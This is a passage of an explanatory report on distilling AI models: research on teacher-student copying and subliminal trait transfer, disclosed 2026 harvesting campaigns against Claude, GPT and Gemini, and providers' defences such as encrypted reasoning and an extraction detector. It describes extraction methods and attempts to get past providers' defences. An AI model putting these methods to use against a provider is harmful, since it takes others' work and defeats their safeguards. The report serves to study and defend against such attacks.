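The measure can understate or overstate a model's ability. If a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, 256 attempts will almost always miss it, so these experiments can't distinguish problems a model never solves from those it solves very rarely. The measure can also credit a model for lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses have about a 23% chance of including the right one. The contrast with reinforcement learning is also less settled than it looked in early 2025, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites studies on both sides.

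The most likely interpretation is that small sets of examples mainly bring out what the base model already has, while very large sets also add knowledge. If so, a copier with a strong base model may need surprisingly few answers, but one whose base model lacks the knowledge has to collect it from the teacher piece by piece.

### When a better teacher makes a worse student

The experiments described so far each involve a few students. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained many teacher-student pairs from scratch, looking for a formula that predicts how good the student will be. The models had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and were trained on up to 512 billion tokens of text.

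They measured quality by a model's loss on ordinary text, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. Lower is better. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 10%. For models trained in the ordinary way, on text without a teacher, the loss falls predictably as the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D increase. For students, the formula is

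L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁·L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ.

L_S is the student's loss and L_T the teacher's. N_S is the student's number of parameters, and D_S is the number of tokens it trains on. L̃_S is the loss the same student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other letters are positive constants fitted to the experiments. The formula matched the results to within about 1%, including those for models stronger than the ones used in fitting.

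The first term in the formula is the teacher's loss, and everything after the plus sign is how far the student falls short of imitating the teacher. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets bigger or sees more text, so a very large student with unlimited data would match its teacher's loss. The factors in the middle grow as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate.

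A better teacher therefore both helps and hinders the student. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the teacher's loss falls from 2.4 to 2.2 while the student's shortfall relative to the teacher grows from 0.2 to 0.5. The student's loss then rises from 2.6 to 2.7. Researchers call this the capacity gap. In experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, improving the teacher past a certain point made the student worse. They attribute this to a gap between teacher and student in the ability to learn, which depends only partly on size. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) had proposed calculating the best teacher's size from the student's. In Busbridge and colleagues' newer formula, the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss.

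The same experiments show that ordinary training always catches up with distillation, given enough text and computing power. Below a certain amount of both, which rises with the student's size, distillation produces a better student from the same resources, provided that the teacher already exists or has other uses. Anyone who would have to train a teacher just to make one student would do better to train the student directly. A copier has an advantage because another company has already paid for the teacher.

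But someone copying a model through an API can't use the formula to work out how many answers to buy. The students in these experiments started from random weights and saw the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, while an API customer starts from a trained model and usually sees only text. Loss on ordinary web text is also only a rough guide to whether a model can solve a hard problem.

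### Students of recent closed models

Two experiments used closed teachers released since the middle of 2025. In one, *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on new prompts from the collection it had trained on. Plain imitation barely changed this student's score, and the improvement came from the discriminator, which gives the student feedback on its own answers. *SODA* (2026) describes the training as one round of plain imitation followed by this feedback. The copier pays for the teacher's answers only once, whereas under a rival method that *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) describes, the copier has to keep paying for the teacher to score the student's new attempts.

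"Comparable" here means that GPT-4o, the grader, scored the student's answers about as highly as the teacher's. The discriminator rewards the student for sounding like the teacher, and Gudibande and colleagues had found that a GPT-4 grader gives high marks for that. The result is good evidence that a small student can give answers to everyday requests that a strong model rates as highly as the teacher's, but much weaker evidence that the student could replace GPT-5-Chat on difficult work, where one would want answers that somebody can check.

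Sun and colleagues copied a narrower skill, the grading of other models' answers, from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others. They measured fidelity, as the share of verdicts on which student and teacher agreed. These are the percentages for a student with 1.7 billion parameters and GPT-5.4 as the teacher, on questions taken from Alpaca's data:

| How the student learned | Same score out of 10 | Within one point | Same choice between two answers | Same ranking |
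| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen questions | 25.0 | 48.7 | 56.3 | 63.0 |
| JudgeStealer | 38.3 | 59.1 | 77.1 | 63.5 |
| Random questions, with reasoning | 32.8 | 58.4 | 85.2 | 62.0 |
| JudgeStealer, with reasoning | 37.0 | 64.4 | 87.7 | 70.9 |

JudgeStealer, a method for choosing questions and reusing the answers, helped most when the student saw only verdicts. Adding written reasoning raised agreement on the choice between two answers even more, and randomly chosen questions with reasoning did better than JudgeStealer without it. That fits the results with R1 and s1, but the comparison is imperfect because GPT-5.4 supplied the reasoning only for the scores, while an open model wrote it for the choices between two answers and the rankings. GPT-5.4 may also have judged more consistently when it had to reason first.

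The paper's headline figures of 73.3%, 87.0% and 71.6% are higher, but they come from an open-weight teacher, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the 73.3% counts every score within one point of the teacher's. The student gave exactly the same score 54% of the time. A very small model can therefore learn a closed model's broad preferences cheaply, but it reproduces the exact scores poorly. Larger students generally came closer to the teacher.

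### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can also pick up a trait that doesn't appear in its training data, an effect they called subliminal learning. For example, they told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. After removing everything except the numbers, they trained a student on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student said "cat" far more often than before this training. The effect depended on the teacher and the student sharing a base model.

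A short calculation suggests why a shared starting point would matter. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount Δ. On any input, their outputs then differ by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes with each weight. A training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that direction and Δ is ΔᵀJᵀJΔ, which equals the squared length of JΔ and so can't be negative. To a first approximation, imitating the teacher on any input, even lists of numbers, therefore never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's. This isn't guaranteed when the two models have different starting points.

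The calculation doesn't predict how strong the effect will be, and in practice it seems to be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models, training each student on 10,000 lists of numbers. LoRA leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, and its "rank" sets how large that addition can be. With a teacher that favored wolves, a Qwen student mentioned a wolf in 21% of its answers at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256, compared with 9% before training. When the researchers trained all the weights in the ordinary way, the effect disappeared.

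Subliminal learning also depended on an instruction that had nothing to do with animals. In one version, every training example began by telling the student that it was ChatGPT. When the test used the same instruction, 98% of the answers mentioned a wolf. When the test instruction named Qwen instead, fewer than 1% did. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. They couldn't check the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues had found it most reliably, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works.

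Subliminal learning offers little to someone copying a closed model, because the copier doesn't have the teacher's base model and the traits in these experiments are preferences, not skills. It matters more to a developer that trains one version of a model on another version's output and assumes that harmless-looking data can't teach harmful traits.

### How much carries over, and whether a student can pass its teacher

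A teacher's manner carries over most easily, as the imitators of ChatGPT showed. Methods of working carry over well if the student's base model can carry out the steps. Knowledge is slower. Taking Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the starting point, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student closed 86% of the gap to R1 on AIME and 77% on MATH500, but only 58% on GPQA Diamond, where a good method is less use to a model that doesn't know the science. (DeepSeek's student may have started from a slightly different version of Qwen, so these shares are approximate.)

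None of these experiments tested a student on long tasks with tools, where small errors can compound. Even for the teacher, success in mathematics is a poor predictor of success at such work. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, about twice the 39.2% of DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model built on the same base. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software, R1 scored 49.2% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 42.0%, so a student that learned all of R1's reasoning would still have gained little on that test.

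A few students have done better than their teachers. This happened in some of the runs by Busbridge and colleagues, although under their formula a student always does worse than its teacher. Sky-T1 scored 56.8% on GPQA Diamond and its teacher 54.5%, but that is a difference of only four or five questions, and Sky-T1 scored lower than its teacher on both mathematics tests.

A student model can keep improving after it has learned from its teacher's answers. Skywork-OR1 started as DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student of R1 and then had further reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* lists its AIME 2024 score as 79.7%, against 79.8% for R1. The further training didn't rely on R1 to correct the student's answers, so the method didn't limit the student to R1's level.

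## How much harvested answers have helped rival developers

In a training experiment, researchers can compare a student model's scores before and after it learns from a teacher. Nobody outside the accused companies can make that comparison for the harvesting campaigns that American developers disclosed in 2026. A provider can count the exchanges it attributes to a rival and examine the prompts, but it can't tell what the rival did with the answers or how good the rival's model would have been without them.

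### What the providers counted

On 12 February, Google and OpenAI both accused others of copying their AI models. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to reproduce its Gemini model's reasoning in languages other than English. The company did not name the culprits, but The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that Google pointed to companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge.

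OpenAI wrote to a committee of the US House of Representatives and accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work. It added that Chinese developers had moved beyond collecting reasoning traces and were also using its models to write training data, clean existing data and rank answers. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) quotes OpenAI's opinion that such use would be "highly beneficial" to someone building a competing model, but this opinion doesn't estimate how much the answers had already helped.

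Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese companies. DeepSeek accounted for over 150,000, on reasoning, grading answers against a marking scheme, and finding versions of politically sensitive questions that would satisfy censors. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, accounted for over 3.4 million, on programming, data analysis, computer vision and agents that use tools. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, on programming and tool use.

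Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from technical records and traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This strongly suggests that MiniMax wanted the newest model's abilities, but it isn't evidence that MiniMax's own model acquired them. Anthropic also wrote that these companies' fast progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but gave no measurement to support this.

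The numbers were much larger by September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the September counts in this table, where a dash means that there is no count:

| Company | February report | September report | Period of the September count |
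| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | – | over 3.4 million | June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 | not stated |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | – | – |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, twelve times the February total. Part of the increase may come from better detection.

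Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, collected reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 for its GLM models, in 770,609 exchanges over ten days. Anthropic says Zhipu first targeted the cybersecurity skills of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model. Zhipu switched to the older Opus 4.6 when Fable's defences proved harder to get past.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a smaller campaign. OpenAI saw 16,000 requests for its models' hidden reasoning from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and says it shut the campaign down by 28 July. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI linked a core group of these users to people associated with Moonshot, but was unsure whether a single actor was behind all the users. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption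 bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

OpenAI called the requests "not necessarily successful", and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* points out that OpenAI did not say how many worked or which models they targeted. A thousand reasoning traces from Gemini were enough to close most of the gap between the student model s1 and its teacher on a mathematics competition, so the 16,000 requests could be valuable if they returned good traces, but would be worth almost nothing if they were refused.

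Some of the exchanges that Anthropic counted also served purposes other than imitation. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and those grades could guide another model's training, so they may be more useful than their short length suggests. Alibaba used Claude to build training infrastructure and help with research, much as any company uses a programming assistant. Moonshot passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as Kimi's. Those replies were commercially useful even if Moonshot never trained on them, though ThePrint reports that Anthropic alleges it did.

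### Billions of tokens against trillions

DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to continue text from the web, books and other sources. If the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report averaged 2,000 tokens each, they contained 32 billion tokens, equal to about 0.2% of V3's pretraining total.

The figure of 2,000 tokens per exchange is only an assumption. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* and arrived at a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens, which would be 1% to 2.7% of V3's pretraining data. Long programming sessions make his figures plausible. But in these sessions the customer's software usually resends the earlier conversation with each request, so adding up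 every exchange counts much of the same text many times. Part of that text is also the customer's own code.

Even 0.2% could matter, because developers don't mix these answers evenly into the pretraining text. They use them mostly in post-training, the later stage that turns a model which continues text into one that follows instructions and solves problems. The training sets for that stage are tiny by comparison. Some of the sizes below come from RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, and the others from Lambert and CNAS:

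| Text | Tokens (approximate) |
| --- | --- |
| Alpaca's training set (2023) | 10 million |
| Tülu 3's training set (2024) | 500 million |
| R1's fine-tuning set, as Epoch AI estimates it | 6.4 billion |
| OpenThoughts 3, a public set of reasoning examples (2025) | 10 billion |
| Olmo 3's fine-tuning set | 20 billion |
| 16 million exchanges at 2,000 tokens each | 32 billion |

DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on a set of examples that amounts to only about 0.04% of V3's pretraining text. R1's small student models, trained on the same set, still made large gains in mathematics.

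DeepSeek's share of the harvested tokens was smaller than R1's fine-tuning set under either assumption about tokens per exchange. DeepSeek made 150,000 exchanges, less than 1% of the total, which come to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens with Lambert's assumption and 0.3 billion with the lower one. CNAS overstates the comparison because it divides Lambert's total equally among the three companies in the February report. It writes that each share would exceed R1's set "by orders of magnitude", but a third of Lambert's total is 50 to 133 billion tokens, which is 8 to 21 times as large as R1's set.

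However, the September figures include 12.1 million exchanges by DeepSeek in two weeks of July. At 2,000 tokens each, these come to about 24 billion tokens, nearly four times R1's fine-tuning set. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges come to about 300 billion tokens, which is more than any developer would need for ordinary fine-tuning, so Alibaba probably either discarded most of them or also used them for something else.

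The amount of text harvested is a poor measure of how much it helps a developer. Lambert points out that answers from a strong teacher model sometimes make a student model worse, in ways that are hard to predict, and that working out how to use them is a research problem. The answers also can't replace large-scale reinforcement learning, which requires the student's own attempts and uses most of its computing power to generate them.

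Harvested answers can still make reinforcement learning more productive, as CNAS notes, because a model already trained on them solves more of the problems. A company with few chips might therefore gain more from harvested answers than their share of the training data suggests, but only if it can also run the reinforcement learning.

### The claim that distillation is the "critical core"

The US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the FBI made the strongest official claim about how much harvested answers have helped rival developers on 8 September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies conclude that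 distillation is "the critical core" of these companies' development rather than a supplement to it.

They infer this from how large and sophisticated the campaigns were. Size is some evidence of importance, because companies rarely put this much effort into something useless. CNAS similarly says that if the campaigns weren't helping, they would be "a remarkable strategic error". That argument is fairly strong for Alibaba, which continued for months and reached nearly three million exchanges a day. It is weaker for a few hundred thousand exchanges, which a company might buy just to find out whether they help. Harvested answers can also help a developer whose success depends mostly on other work.

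The agencies also list the models that each company used, and some of the dates are odd. They write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but at least eight of the twelve teachers came out after that. DeepSeek did go on to release newer versions of both models, so the table sets most of the listed teachers beside the first DeepSeek release that came after them:

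| Teacher on the agencies' list | Released | Next DeepSeek release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | spring 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, six days later |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, about two weeks later |
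| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The list could make sense if "R1 and V3" means the whole families, including later versions up to V3.2. But the stated period ends in mid-2025, before Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 existed, so either the period or part of the list must be wrong.

The list is little help in explaining the version of R1 that surprised the industry in January 2025. The only teacher models on it that certainly existed by then are GPT-4 and GPT-4o, neither of which writes long reasoning traces. The list doesn't include the obvious candidate, o1, which was the only OpenAI model of that kind on general sale when DeepSeek was building R1. Lambert recalls that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of stealing its reasoning traces. The skills that the agencies say DeepSeek took are also mostly things like legal work, writing and answering questions, not the mathematics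 for which R1 became famous.

MiniMax's entry has a similar problem. The agencies write that the company used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve its M2 model in late 2025. M2 came out in October and Gemini 3 Pro in November, so Gemini 3 Pro could have helped only a later version. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download, so Moonshot could have run that model on its own computers and collected as many answers as it liked.

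The agencies claim that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 is dated 9 June 2026, and Moonshot was already denying in July that it had made K3 by distillation. If Moonshot got access to Fable 5 as soon as it appeared, it had less than eight weeks to use the answers in K3. That is enough time for a late round of fine-tuning, which took less than half an hour for s1, but hardly enough to collect a large amount of text and then pretrain a big model on it. Moonshot could therefore have used Fable 5's answers to fine-tune K3, but most of K3's training was probably over before Fable 5 was available.

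Anthropic's own report gives this claim little support. Anthropic says only one case of misuse in the report, a distillation case, involved models of the Fable or Mythos class. Zhipu made the attempt on Fable that Infobae recounts. Most of the customer requests that Moonshot passed on went to Opus. But Anthropic presents its cases as examples, not a complete list, and the agencies may have evidence they haven't published.

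After a seven-month investigation, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party made as strong a claim as the agencies. Their joint report found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". This is not fully independent confirmation, because the committees drew on the agencies' advisory. They name Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops the Cursor programming tool, as the companies that gave them documents and briefings. Those companies could explain why Americans use Chinese models, but they had no special knowledge of how the models were trained. The committees also received classified briefings and consulted American developers, so they may know more than they published.

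According to the same finding, American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models. If so, some of the progress comes from data that Chinese developers bought rather than answers they harvested.

### What the accused and the doubters say

DeepSeek gave the most specific reply in September 2025, before most of these accusations, when *Nature* published its R1 paper. Its researchers told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. But they acknowledged that the web pages used to pretrain R1's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI models, so the base model may have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly.

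Outsiders can't check that statement without the training data. But reinforcement learning could credibly explain R1's reasoning without harvested traces, because it alone had brought an early version close to R1's level in mathematics. The agencies' claims could also be partly true alongside DeepSeek's, since a company could develop mathematical reasoning by itself and take legal writing from someone else's model.

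The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of harvested data. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report says the figure covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments, including those on data. So the agencies are right that $5.6 million was not the full cost of the model, but this doesn't show that harvesting made up much of the rest.

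Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3 came from distillation. In July, about two months before OpenAI made its accusation, Greg Brockman, its president, thought it "too early" to know if Moonshot had trained on answers from the company's models.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the agencies' advisory the day after it came out. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the ministry said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique. Chinese regulators had already defended distillation in July, at a meeting with American officials in Chengdu. They said they were open to acting against it when it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no commitments.

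Anthropic had also accused Alibaba in a letter that Reuters reported in June. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called such accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic accused SenseTime in September of buying transcripts of conversations with Claude. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment.

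Other critics point out that American developers trained their models on other people's work without permission. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books. The comparison is relevant to whether the complaint is fair, but not to how much the Chinese models gained.

Lambert accepts that a modest amount of data from the best model can greatly improve a skill for which a developer has no training programme of its own, and he thinks Anthropic's worry is reasonable. But he doesn't think distillation is a crucial factor in the later training of Chinese models. He called the effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges "negligible" and guessed that a small team was experimenting. That judgement looks right for the February figures but doesn't cover the 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic counted in July. His points about reinforcement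 learning and the difficulty of using the answers apply to the larger figures too.

Some supporters of tough measures share part of his uncertainty. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, recommend sanctions against the companies involved but concede that the size of the transfer is "unclear and disputed". They also warn that distillation can make Chinese developers' own abilities look greater than they are. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access for good would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent companies such as Moonshot more than large ones with plenty of their own data.

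In November, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. The article, which The Straits Times ran as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, describes how training on US models' answers has spread from universities into ordinary industry. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to train a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models.

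These documents are better evidence of actual use than a provider's logs, because the people who did the training wrote them. They show that Chinese developers have trained models on American models' answers, often openly. But the examples involve particular skills and mostly smaller models, and Reuters adds that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

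### Why a short lag doesn't reveal its cause

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months. The House committees argue that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month lag, especially in cybersecurity. They cite an open-weight model from Zhipu, which an American developer judged in September 2026 to be about as good as Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building complete cyber exploits. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The lag in this example is still about five months, and in only one skill, so it only slightly weakens the assumption.

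A measured lag reflects everything the follower did, so the lag alone can't show how much harvested answers helped. A company that is seven months behind might have been twelve months behind without them, or only seven and a half.

Developers who are behind can catch up in many other ways, such as reading published research, hiring experienced people, and avoiding approaches that others have found not to work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers replicating other developers' innovations as one way for a company with less computing power to keep pace. Lambert says Chinese developers approach benchmarks differently, which makes them look somewhat closer to the leaders than they are.

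CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming tests than on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. Copying American models would produce this pattern, since programming answers are easy to collect, but so would focusing limited resources on skills that customers pay for.

Zhipu's skill at cyber exploits shows how hard it is to tell how much harvested answers have helped. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to take this skill from Fable and gave up, yet its model turned out to be very good at it. Zhipu may have learned the skill from other models, since it turned to Opus 4.6 and the agencies say it took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. But it may also have developed the skill itself, and the test score is consistent with either explanation.

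The origin of a model's abilities is also getting harder to trace. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, so a developer may not need Claude or GPT. If one company trains on Claude's answers and publishes its model, a second company can learn from that model without sending Anthropic a query.

### Evidence that would measure the contribution

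The clearest test would be to train the same model with and without the harvested answers and compare the results. CNAS explains that people outside the companies can't do this because they don't have access to the original model, its private training data or the harvested answers, and because repeating a full training run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

A smaller experiment is feasible, because the answers matter mostly after pretraining and several accused companies publish their models' weights. Researchers could take an earlier open-weight model, fine-tune one copy on answers from a consenting American provider and another on answers the model produced and checked itself, and then give both the same reinforcement learning. Comparing the two would show whether a few billion tokens of the provider's answers still make a large difference after modern reinforcement learning.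 It would not show what happened at Moonshot or Alibaba.

Providers that watched a campaign could also disclose which narrow topics its prompts covered. Anthropic, for example, followed MiniMax's campaign from data collection to the release of the model. If Anthropic disclosed the topics, testers could check whether MiniMax's new model had improved more on them than on similar topics that the prompts missed. A larger improvement on the covered topics would suggest that the harvested answers helped, because a general decision to work on programming would not explain it. However, MiniMax might also have collected its own data on those topics.

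Shared mistakes are another clue. Suppose two unrelated models each get 80% of 1,000 four-option questions right and make their errors independently. They will both be wrong on about 40 questions, and will pick the same wrong option on about 13 of those if they choose among wrong options at random. A much larger overlap suggests a common source. But real models share many mistakes because they were trained on the same web, including pages that ChatGPT wrote, so the overlap should be compared with that of models whose developers can document that they never used the suspected teacher's answers for training. Even then, a large overlap would show that some copying took place, but not how much of the model's ability came from it.

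Cutting off access is another way to test how much the answers helped. If OpenAI did end the July campaign, Moonshot's progress on the skills those answers covered should slow relative to its progress on other skills, provided that the answers were important and Moonshot couldn't replace them. The slowdown may take several model releases to appear, because a company can keep training on stored answers. Examining the companies' own records would be the quickest way to find out, since developers routinely train small versions of a model with and without a dataset before deciding whether to use it.

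## Whether a provider can sell access and prevent copying

A rival would have little reason to copy a skill if copying took as long and cost as much as developing it independently, so a provider doesn't have to make copying impossible. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) says that distillation lets companies mimic leading models "for a fraction of the development time and cost".

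Suppose a rival could develop a skill for $10 million, or copy it by training on a million good answers at $1 each. Copying would save $9 million. If the provider blocks 90% of the rival's requests but charges for all of them, a good answer costs $10 and the saving disappears. In general, blocking a share b of requests while charging for all of them multiplies the price of a good answer by 1/(1 − b), so blocking 99% multiplies it by 100. If blocked requests are free, the rival's fees don't rise, and its only added expense is the work of making more requests. Delaying the copy also helps the provider, because a copy of last year's model is worth less once customers can buy this year's.

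The opposing case is that a student model can learn from any answer a customer can use. The accuracy that makes a translation of a French contract useful to a client also makes it good training data. Interconnects describes most distillation as "rather benign" work of this kind, in which a developer uses another company's model to process and refine existing data. Hiding the model's reasoning doesn't prevent distillation, and Quanta Magazine notes that a student can learn "quite a bit" from answers alone. A provider that made its answers useless for training would also make them useless to customers.

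That argument is strong for a single answer but weaker for a large collection. A customer usually wants one answer, while a copier wants thousands, preferably varied and with the reasoning included. A provider can use these differences to defend against copying without making any one answer worse.

### Showing less

Providers can return less information with each answer. Withholding probabilities made copying much more expensive for Tramèr and colleagues but didn't stop them.

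For language models, the reasoning trace now matters more than the probabilities. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic as calling transcripts of Claude's reasoning the "most valuable kind of data" for distillers. Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues (2025) studied which parts of an example (the question, the reasoning or the answer) a student model needs. They found that training on the reasoning alone can be effective when it includes the information in the question and the answer, as when a trace restates the problem, works through it and reaches the solution.

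Claude's API returns the model's reasoning only in encrypted blocks. The customer's software can't read them, but it sends them back with the next message so that the model can continue from its earlier thinking. Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* describes a newer check, in which the API compares the returned conversation with the one that produced the block and returns an error if they don't match. The check applies to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four slightly older models, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most abuse from new accounts. On some models, a block can be used only by the account that created it or a linked account.

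These checks also cause trouble for honest developers. Many programs shorten the early part of a long conversation to save space, or change the available tools halfway through, and some of these programs now need rewriting. A developer can have the API drop the affected reasoning instead, but without it the model may use many more tokens. Customers also can't check how the model reached an answer.

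If a provider hides a model's reasoning, customers can't recover it by asking the same question again. But the provider still sells the final answers, and a developer can use them to check a student model's own attempts.

### Recognising collection across many accounts

Anthropic says the 16 million exchanges it disclosed in February came through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each. Many honest customers send that many, so a provider has to look for patterns across accounts. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that Anthropic was building classifiers to detect coordinated activity. The company also tightened identity checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, and shared technical indicators with other developers and cloud companies.

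Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, test a detector that judges queries in bulk:

1. A small language model turns each query into a list of numbers, with similar lists for queries about similar things.
2. The detector takes a window of 1,500 incoming queries and compares it with several batches of past honest queries.
3. It raises an alarm if the window differs from honest traffic more than batches of honest traffic usually differ from each other.

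The measure of difference, called maximum mean discrepancy, is the average similarity among the honest queries, plus the average similarity among the queries in the window, minus twice the average similarity between the two groups. If honest queries have an average similarity of 0.30 to one another, an ordinary window gives 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.60 = 0. A window whose queries have an average similarity of 0.60 to one another but only 0.25 to the honest ones gives 0.30 + 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.40. The method needs examples of honest traffic but not of harvesting.

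They tried it on fourteen pairings of harvesting queries with ordinary ones, including medical questions and questions about Wikipedia text:

| Share of harvesting queries in the window | Windows that raised an alarm |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

Liu and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of comparisons between two honest batches would exceed it, but the false alarm rate was only 0.3%. This is probably because each window's score is an average over 20 comparisons, which evens out chance differences.

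The 0.3% false-alarm rate applies to windows of 1,500 queries. A provider with 150 million honest queries a day would have 100,000 windows and about 300 false alarms. When an alarm is correct, somebody still has to find the harvesting queries, which at a 5% share would be only 75 of the 1,500. The ordinary queries in the experiment also came largely from public datasets, such as film reviews and yes-or-no questions, each more uniform than a real provider's traffic. A hospital that starts sending thousands of medical questions could look unusual without doing anything wrong.

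### What Anthropic measured in October

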